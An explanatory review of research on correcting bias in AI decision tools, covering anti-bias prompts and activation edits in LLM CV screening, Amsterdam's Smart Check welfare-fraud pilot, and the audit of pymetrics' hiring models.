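The easiest way to correct bias in a language model is to add an instruction to its prompt. A company can write an anti-bias instruction without access to the model's training data or internals, and use it in every tool it builds. Researchers test these instructions with pairs of prompts that differ only in a signal of race or gender, such as a name. An instruction transfers if the gap between groups in the model's decisions stays small when the rest of the prompt changes.

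### Short instructions in simple tests

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job or approve a mortgage. Each question described a person in a paragraph and asked for a yes or no, where yes was always the better outcome for that person. Combining the 70 decisions with nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 questions.

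They measured bias in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. A group's score is its log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. If his chance of a yes were 50%, a group with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance. Without an anti-bias instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when a name was the only clue to race.

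Several instructions brought the scores close to zero. One of the best told the model that discrimination was illegal, and another asked it to decide as if someone had removed all protected characteristics from the profile. They reduced the average score to about 0.15, which is still enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

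Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions in other styles. Emotional wording increased the bias, and a formal list of facts reduced it. They tested the instructions only with the original wording. They also warned that results might differ for longer documents such as CVs.

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, took 334 CVs from a public dataset, added names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and asked GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude whether each CV suited a job category. They detected no race or gender gap even without an anti-bias instruction, so there was no measured gap for an instruction to reduce.

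Claude treated some CVs differently if they mentioned a pregnancy or support for a political party. Veldanda and colleagues repeated the test with an equal opportunity statement in the prompt. The table shows the gap in Claude's true positive rate (the share of suitable CVs it accepted) in percentage points.

| Comparison | Statement in prompt | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
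| Pregnant or not | No | 27.9 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Pregnant or not | Yes | 2.1 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Democrat or Republican | No | 47.1 | 38.7 | 33.9 |
| Democrat or Republican | Yes | 48.3 | 39.7 | 34.4 |

The equal opportunity statement nearly closed the pregnancy gap but did not change the political one. This may be because such statements usually name the characteristics that employment law protects, which in much of the US don't include party support. A company that tested its instruction only on pregnancy would not have found that the political gap remained.

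### Adding details of a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked whether anti-bias instructions still work when a prompt is more like one an employer would write. They cite both 2023 studies as evidence that prompting removes race and gender bias, although only Tamkin and colleagues found such a bias before adding the instructions.

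They used 111 IT CVs from the same public dataset and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

1. A short reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A stronger warning, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, against favouring or disfavouring any group.
3. A request to check for hidden assumptions and arbitrary requirements.
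4. A long statement on fair hiring, which says that favouring either race is wrong.

The simple prompt asked whether to interview the candidate. The realistic version added that the job was at Meta, gave its locations, and included text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points.

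| Model | Simple prompt, average | Meta details, average | Meta details, range across instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 to 14.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 to 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 7.1 to 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 5.4 to 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 to 9.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.5 |

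Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap grew in every model, reaching almost 12 points in one, and favoured Black candidates each time. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less. Even with the simple prompt, GPT-4o had a gender gap, which was 6.8 points under the third instruction.

No instruction was best for every model. With the Meta details, the second instruction produced Mistral's smallest race gap but one of Gemini's largest. With the first instruction, Mistral recommended 44.1% of Black candidates and 29.7% of white candidates, which gives white candidates an impact ratio of 0.67 and fails the four-fifths rule.

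Meta's careers page praises varied backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks removed that part of the text and tested the three commercial models again. The gaps stayed about the same size. Bias in the same direction also appeared with details from General Motors and from Palantir.

With the Meta details in the prompt, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer brought the average race gap below 4 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Karvonen and Marks added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Even a moderate gap can mean a large relative difference in selection rates when a model selects few people. Under the third instruction, GPT-4o recommended 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.50.

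The interview rate may explain part of the difference between the simple and realistic tests. With the simple prompt, the four Gemma and Mistral models recommended 86% to 95% of candidates on average, which left few decisions for a preference to change. Adding the Meta details reduced Mistral's rate from 87% to 40% and Gemma-3 12B's from 86% to 54%, and these two models had the largest gaps. But the interview rate can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Sonnet 4 recommended about 82% of candidates in both a simple test and a Meta test, and its race gap was 1.4 points in the simple test and 7.5 in the Meta test. A company should still test its tool at the interview rate it plans to use.

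The tables contain no results without an instruction, so they don't show how much the instructions helped in either setting. The gaps in the Meta test might have been even larger without the instructions. But the experiment shows that a company can't assume a small gap in a simple test will stay small in a realistic one, even with the same model, CVs and instruction.

### Reasons that don't mention race

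A recruiter who reads the model's written reasoning would probably not notice the bias. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and GPT-4o to check the reasoning for references to race or gender, and found none. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 in a test where it recommended Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when the name and pronouns changed, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

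One of these CVs described about 20 years of military IT work. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the model cited a lack of experience at modern technology companies and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable alone, so an auditor has to compare decisions across many pairs of CVs.

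Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and signalled race through membership of a college alumni group, using the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College for Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory for white ones. With the Meta details, all four Gemma and Mistral models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, by averages of 2.3 to 7.6 points.

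### Editing the model's activations

Instead of telling a model to ignore race, an engineer can try to remove the information from its internal numbers (activations). Karvonen and Marks did this in the four models whose internals they could access. Their method has four steps, shown here for race:

1. Run the model on short profiles of Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
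2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
3. Find where each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation, v, to the midpoint:

new v = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

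Suppose the white average is 6 along u and the Black average is 2, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 up by 1.5, so both end at 4. It changes nothing perpendicular to u. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender in every layer of the model and at every piece of text. A simpler edit that set the position along u to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

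They calculated the directions from the short, artificial profiles that Tamkin and colleagues created, then applied them to real CVs with the Meta details, so the experiment directly tests transfer. In the table of results, race gaps are again the Black rate minus the white rate. General ability is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Loss of general ability | Average interview rate before and after |
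|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 points | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 points | 53.5%, 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 points | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 points | 79.6%, 79.3% |

The edit also worked with the General Motors details and the top-10% rule. It reduced the gaps between colleges too, although it was derived from profiles that signalled race in a different way. The edit would probably have had little effect on those gaps if the models had preferred Howard and Morehouse for reasons unrelated to race.

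Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%. This figure averages the gaps under the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under the third instruction and men by 3.2 under the fourth. A company would use only one instruction, so the gap for that instruction matters more than the average. With so few CVs, though, a gap of 1 or 2 points reflects only a few decisions.

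The edit can also change how many people get an interview. Under the first instruction with the Meta details, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's interview rate from 43% to 72% for white candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. Removing a preference for Black candidates doesn't explain the 17-point rise in their rate. An employer would therefore have to check again whether the tool was selecting suitable people.

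Another study had less success with internal edits. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, located race information in a small Gemma model and a small Llama model during university admissions decisions, then used it to correct other decisions. In Gemma, an edit derived from admissions decisions reduced the bias score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67. Other transfers in Gemma worked less well, and in Llama the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in new settings. Karvonen and Marks add that the edits generalised poorly across prompt templates.

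Nguyen and Tan conclude that a model represents race differently for different decisions, so developers will probably need a separate correction for each. The two studies used different models and different ways of finding the race signal, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. For example, larger models may represent race more consistently. Testing both methods on the same models would help to show which one does.

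Employers that use GPT-4o or Claude through the developer's service would also depend on the developer to edit the activations and test the edit on the employers' prompts.

### Anonymous CVs in Singapore

Many employers hide names to reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much other details in a CV reveal about a candidate's ethnicity and gender. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a CV for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each CV. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, chosen to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance.

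Tan and colleagues asked models to guess the candidate's background, and the models were almost always right. They could identify ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from activities and hobbies.

Tan and colleagues then used 18 models to assess the CVs in two ways. In one test, a model chose between each version and a neutral CV without the added details. In the other, it scored every CV separately, and the researchers counted how often each group received the top score for a job. Chinese men did best in both tests. Indian candidates did worst in the comparison, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. In the scoring test, men also ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, unlike in the American tests by Karvonen and Marks.

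In the direct comparison, the average gap between the highest and lowest group win rates was 6.5 percentage points without an explanation and 7.2 points when the models had to give a short explanation before deciding. In the scoring test, the gap in top scores grew from 6.3 to 7.2 points. The effect varied between models, and Tan and colleagues found no statistically significant overall increase or decrease. Requiring explanations is therefore not a reliable way to reduce bias, but the evidence that it increases bias is weak.

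The added details might have mattered for reasons other than ethnicity, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues checked this with CVs that differed only in the language listed. The Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but does not exclude it, because a language can be useful even to an employer that doesn't ask for it. The details were deliberately stereotypical, and most real CVs would contain weaker clues to ethnicity.

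### Changes in the direction of bias

Earlier concerns about automated hiring were mostly that models copied discrimination against Black applicants and women. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 to see whether this still happens. For each model they created 24,024 pairs of applications to real US jobs, identical except that one name was associated with Black people and the other with white people. They ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models.

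The table shows six of the models. Positive numbers favour white or male candidates, and negative numbers favour Black or female ones.

| Model | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
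| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names was slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large US employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, the evidence was weaker for two more, and four showed no significant gap. Veldanda and colleagues had found no racial bias in GPT-3.5, but a 2-point gap would have been hard to detect with only 334 CVs.

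Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias against minorities and later moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, but GLM-5.1, one of the newest models in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The study also includes only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured women and people who weren't white in the tests by Tamkin and colleagues. Differences between developers may therefore explain as much of the variation in bias between models as the passage of time does.

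Other studies from the same period disagree about the direction of bias. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reported significant racial and gender bias in three models that ranked CVs, and Tan and colleagues cite research from that year in which models preferred white-associated profiles. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented CVs and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured Black candidates in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no bias in four models when its researchers changed names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

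The direction of bias evidently depends on the model, the task, the prompt and the groups compared, so a correction that raises one group's scores may not transfer. Separate results for Black men and Black women are also needed, because an average for all Black candidates can hide a disadvantage for the men.

Gao and colleagues found much smaller gaps than the largest ones Karvonen and Marks found. But the prompts Gao and colleagues used named only the company, job title, location and date, with no culture text, top-10% rule or anti-bias instruction. The small gaps therefore don't show that newer models would stay fair in the more realistic test.

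### Legal instructions and newer models

In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) tested newer models with different instructions and contexts in another part of hiring. They asked 18 models to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the 200 questions, such as those about childcare arrangements or religious holidays, were unlawful under US federal law or official guidance, so a random selection would be 25% unlawful on average.

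When the models had only details about the job, none had a rate above 6.6%. Nghiem and colleagues then added memos from the employer, such as a company policy requiring interviewers to assess certain personal matters. This policy memo raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from zero to 63.4%. The rate among human resources professionals who did the same task also rose, from 1.2% to 11.6%.

An instruction naming the relevant laws helped considerably. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rate over four memos from 36.9% to 1.2%, and reduced the professionals' rate under the policy memo to 1.9%. Adding excerpts from the laws made little further difference for most models.

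Some newer models rarely chose unlawful questions even without the instruction. When a memo said that the company's insurer required candidates without pre-existing conditions, GPT-4o-mini chose unlawful questions 41.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 0.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 also chose them close to 0% of the time under every memo.

These instructions were more robust than the ones Karvonen and Marks tested, possibly because violations are easier to detect. A model can recognise a single unlawful question, whereas in CV screening each decision can look reasonable and the bias appears only across many decisions. Good results in *HireWatch* therefore don't show that a model will treat candidates equally when it chooses whom to interview.

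### Limits of simulated applications

Paired tests isolate the effect of a name by holding everything else constant. For the same reason, they can't predict selection rates among real applicants, whose qualifications, careers and writing styles may differ between groups. A model that shows no difference between groups in a paired test could still fail the four-fifths rule, for instance by penalising employment gaps that are more common among women.

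Most of these tests also have no record of who would have done the job well. Veldanda and colleagues knew which job category each CV came from, but that is a poor substitute for performance at work. Without performance data, researchers can show that a model changes its decision when a name changes, but not which decision was wrong.

The realistic tests were still far from a complete hiring process. Karvonen and Marks used CVs from a single field, left out detailed job descriptions, and compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. The models judged each candidate separately, whereas an employer with ten interview places has to compare applicants. The researchers also counted the models' answers as decisions, although in practice a recruiter may overrule them.

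## A live trial of a corrected model: welfare screening in Amsterdam

Unlike simulated applications, a live trial can show what happens when a corrected system screens real people and officials act on the result. Amsterdam ran such a trial in 2023 with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city had found that the model wrongly flagged migrants too often, and had corrected it. On live applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants.

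The most detailed analysis is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The newsroom, which also investigated Rotterdam's fraud model, asked Amsterdam for its documents and code in January 2023, and the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals for eight comparisons based on gender, age, nationality and parenthood. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, adds interviews with people on both sides of the dispute.

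### How Smart Check scored applications

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated by having Smart Check take over the caseworker's first screening.

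Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main purpose as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. Catching fraud was another aim. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. The model flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56.

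When the system flagged an application, an enforcement employee first checked whether it merited investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the decision, so a flag did not automatically stop anyone's benefits.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled according to whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled migrants' applications as worth investigating more often than other people's, the model would have learned to give migrants higher scores.

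The training cases were also very different from ordinary applications. More than 50% of them were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A score of 0.56 therefore didn't mean a 56% chance that a new application was worth investigating. If half of the training cases and 7% of new applications were worth investigating, the odds would be 1 in the training data and about 0.075 in practice. If such applications also looked alike in both groups, multiplying the odds behind a score of 0.56 by 0.075 would give a real chance of about 9%. To flag only applications with a real chance above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

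### Choosing a fairness measure

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the chance that a member of a group is wrongly flagged. An unnecessary investigation can be stressful or even traumatic, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

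The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. The city only has to check the people the model flagged and count everyone in each group, whereas the rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications had nothing wrong with them. But the false positive share changes with base rates even if the model's error rates stay the same.

### The first test

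In May 2022 the city tested the original model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

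Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model. The last two rows of the table follow from them by arithmetic.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share worth investigating (base rate) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

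Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so a city that measured bias by the false discovery rate would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people. The base rates are close to those in the training data and far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the percentages don't reliably show how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

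The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

### Reweighting the past investigations

The city corrected the model by reweighting the past investigations and retraining it. Developers normally weight each combination of group and label by the number of cases expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026, *Reweighting is not Harmless*).

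Suppose the city had 100 past investigations of people with Western nationalities and 100 of people with non-Western nationalities, and caseworkers had labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating.

| Group and label | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
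| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. The developers needed people's nationalities to calculate the weights, but the finished model could score an application without the applicant's nationality.

After the correction, the model's false positive share on the pre-pilot applications was almost the same for people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. However, the city had discovered the bias on the same pre-pilot applications, so reducing it there was weak evidence that the correction would transfer to new ones.

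Reweighting can also equalise errors by making them more common in one group. In simulations of medical predictions, Ionescu and colleagues found that it increased the share of missed cases in the group where the illness was more common. When that group was a minority, the share rose by 6 percentage points, and this increase accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed cases.

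Amsterdam's correction also had side effects. It substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, because the city had adjusted only for nationality.

The city did not know about the effect on parents because its bias analysis had not compared applicants with and without children. Lighthouse Reports found the effect by requesting that comparison. The correction had already made the model worse for another group before the city used it on live applications.

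### The live pilot

In 2023 the city began using the corrected model on incoming applications, and investigations now had real consequences. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, which publishes the city's account of the project. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

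The corrected model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both patterns were the reverse of the original model's and matched the caseworkers' bias.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly increased, while the likelihood of finding an application worth investigating barely changed from the old process. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded in its final evaluation that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The city could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

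The accounts also differ on what the caseworkers did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better depends on comparing it with caseworkers' decisions about earlier applicants, who may have differed from those in the pilot.

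### Possible reasons for the reversal

The city corrected the model before the pilot and checked it on earlier applications, where it still wrongly flagged men more often than women. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged women more often. This reversal is the clearest sign of a change that reweighting alone can't explain. Unless the reversal was due to chance, the applicants, the judgements about them or the use of the model must have changed.

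One possible explanation is that the mix of applicants changed. The pre-pilot applications covered almost a full year, while the pilot lasted a few months and began more than a year after that period ended. For example, if more Dutch applicants in the summer of 2023 had several registered addresses or had received benefits before, their scores could have risen even though their applications were correct. The city could check this by comparing the 15 features across the two periods.

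A change in base rates alone is a less convincing explanation. Suppose the corrected model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group when the base rates were 47% for Dutch people and 60% for others, as in the table for the original model. Its false positive rates would have been 15/53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15/40, or 38%, for non-Dutch ones. If the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups and those rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag 26% of all Dutch applicants and 35% of all non-Dutch ones. In the pilot, however, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. Base rates could explain this only if non-Dutch applicants were still much more likely than Dutch ones to submit an application worth investigating.

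The labels may have changed instead. "Investigation-worthy" was a judgement, and staff whose rechecks had no consequences may have judged applications differently from staff handling live cases. If staff more readily cleared women and Dutch applicants after checking them, more flags on those groups would count as wrong, whether a caseworker or the model had raised them. This could explain why the pilot's bias matched the bias in the caseworkers' own decisions, though the match might be a coincidence. A second team could test this by assessing a sample of the same applications without knowing the first team's verdicts or the applicants' nationalities.

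The threshold was almost certainly too low. Lighthouse Reports points out that false positives had become much more common relative to false negatives, as expected after training on data with so many suspicious cases. Raising the threshold would have reduced wrong flags and might also have changed the gap between groups, as it did in the police's facial recognition searches. But a low threshold doesn't explain why Dutch applicants and women now fared worse. Lighthouse Reports considers this change in bias harder to explain than the excess of flags.

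Chance is difficult to rule out because the figures in Lighthouse Reports' analysis are percentages, without group sizes or margins of error. The significance of the 22% gender gap depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied:

| Wrongly flagged, men | Wrongly flagged, women | z | Significant at 1.96? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 12.2% | 1.4 | No |
| 20.0% | 24.4% | 2.1 | Yes |

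The relative gap is 22% in both rows. The evidence would be weaker if the groups were very unequal in size. Checking eight comparisons also raises the chance that at least one shows a large gap by chance alone.

The data are somewhat uncertain. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test cases. Its new results for the reweighted model supported the same conclusions as its bias report, but the figures differed by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. It saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

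None of these explanations is established, and several could be true at once. The pilot is good evidence that the correction's success on the pre-pilot applications did not guarantee success in live use. It is much weaker evidence about why the correction failed, or whether a similar one would fail in another city.

### Disagreement about the lesson

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024.

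Officials could see this as a responsible experiment with a safeguard that worked. The city had tested for bias, consulted outside experts, published information about the model and measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison. It had begun with a limited trial and stopped when it could not be sure the model was fair. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, did not think the results were necessarily a reason to abandon the project. He wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

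The trial revealed a problem that the earlier tests had missed, but it exposed real applicants to unnecessary investigations and could not identify the problem's cause. The city would have learned more by first running the corrected model on new applications without acting on the scores, while caseworkers continued to make their own decisions. Staff could then have checked all the applications the model flagged and a random sample of the rest.

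In March 2022, long before the pilot, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, called on the city to stop the project. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to treating a person's year of birth as a sign of risk. The developers removed age and other variables in response, but the council still opposed the model.

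Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought reweighting could not fix the project. A model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. In November 2023 he recommended that the city stop using Smart Check because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

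The result for parents supports de Zwart's warning about groups that nobody checks. The city could have included parents in its tests and adjusted the model again, so the result doesn't show that the problem was impossible to fix. The Participation Council's objection would apply even to a model with equal errors in every group. No pilot could settle whether catching a small number of incorrect applications justifies profiling everyone who applies.

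Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, also questioned the cost. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally. The city had told council members about the project only in the month it planned to begin the pilot.

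Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that when the city ended the pilot, it went back to a process with biases of its own. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the model did in the pilot. Without comparable figures for the size of each gap, it is unclear whether withdrawing the model made screening fairer.

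Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and an immediate halt to their use until a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026).

The city has also planned a way to study human bias. In a 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has biases. He announced a trial in which enforcement staff would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks could show how often people in each group break the rules even when nothing about them looks suspicious. Smart Check's training data could not provide that information because it came from cases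 that caseworkers had chosen to investigate.

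## Audits of hiring tools across employers and positions

A company that sells hiring software repeats its bias correction for every client, whereas Amsterdam tried only one corrected model, so researchers can use the company's records to measure how often corrected models stay fair with new applicants. The best-documented case is pymetrics, which tested its models for adverse impact before launch. Researchers later obtained the recommendations those models made on more than 4 million real applications.

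### How pymetrics built and corrected its models

Applicants play a core set of 12 online games taken from psychology experiments. Nobody wins or loses. The software records how each person plays, for instance how much risk they take, and turns this into a list of numbers that a model can use.

pymetrics trained each model to tell a client's best employees in a role from past players, without any data on race or sex. It then tested the model on a separate "bias group". Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe this group as usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each protected group.

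A data scientist compared the groups' pass rates. If the model violated the four-fifths rule, the search continued with a different combination of game features. Suppose reaction speed helps identify a client's best employees but gives one group an impact ratio of 0.70. A model without that feature might reach 0.85 and be almost as accurate.

pymetrics checked the ratio at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores, the usual cut-offs for "recommended" and "highly recommended". Among equally accurate models, data scientists were supposed to choose the least biased, according to Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. If no model passed, pymetrics could ask the client to reconsider which employees counted as its best. Otherwise it launched nothing.

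Pymetrics tested its mitigation on the bias group, so whether the mitigation transferred to the applicants for each job depended on how closely those applicants resembled the group.

### A paid audit of the code

In 2020 pymetrics funded an audit of this process by researchers at Northeastern University, who published the results in 2021. To limit the conflict of interest, the company paid the university through a grant before seeing any findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from pymetrics and could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix a problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, although it states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

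The auditors examined the code behind seven finished client projects. pymetrics picked five of these at random and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. Only the seventh came with its data, and the auditors did most of their work on it.

The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also tried to trick the code with false data about a client's employees, as a client might if it wanted a biased model. The code never passed a biased model in these tests. It either found a fair one or found no acceptable model. The software did not prevent pymetrics employees from launching an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

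The auditors also looked for problems in how pymetrics prepared its data. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the typical value, and some racial groups had more gaps than others. Filling the gaps in other ways made little difference to the model's impact ratio.

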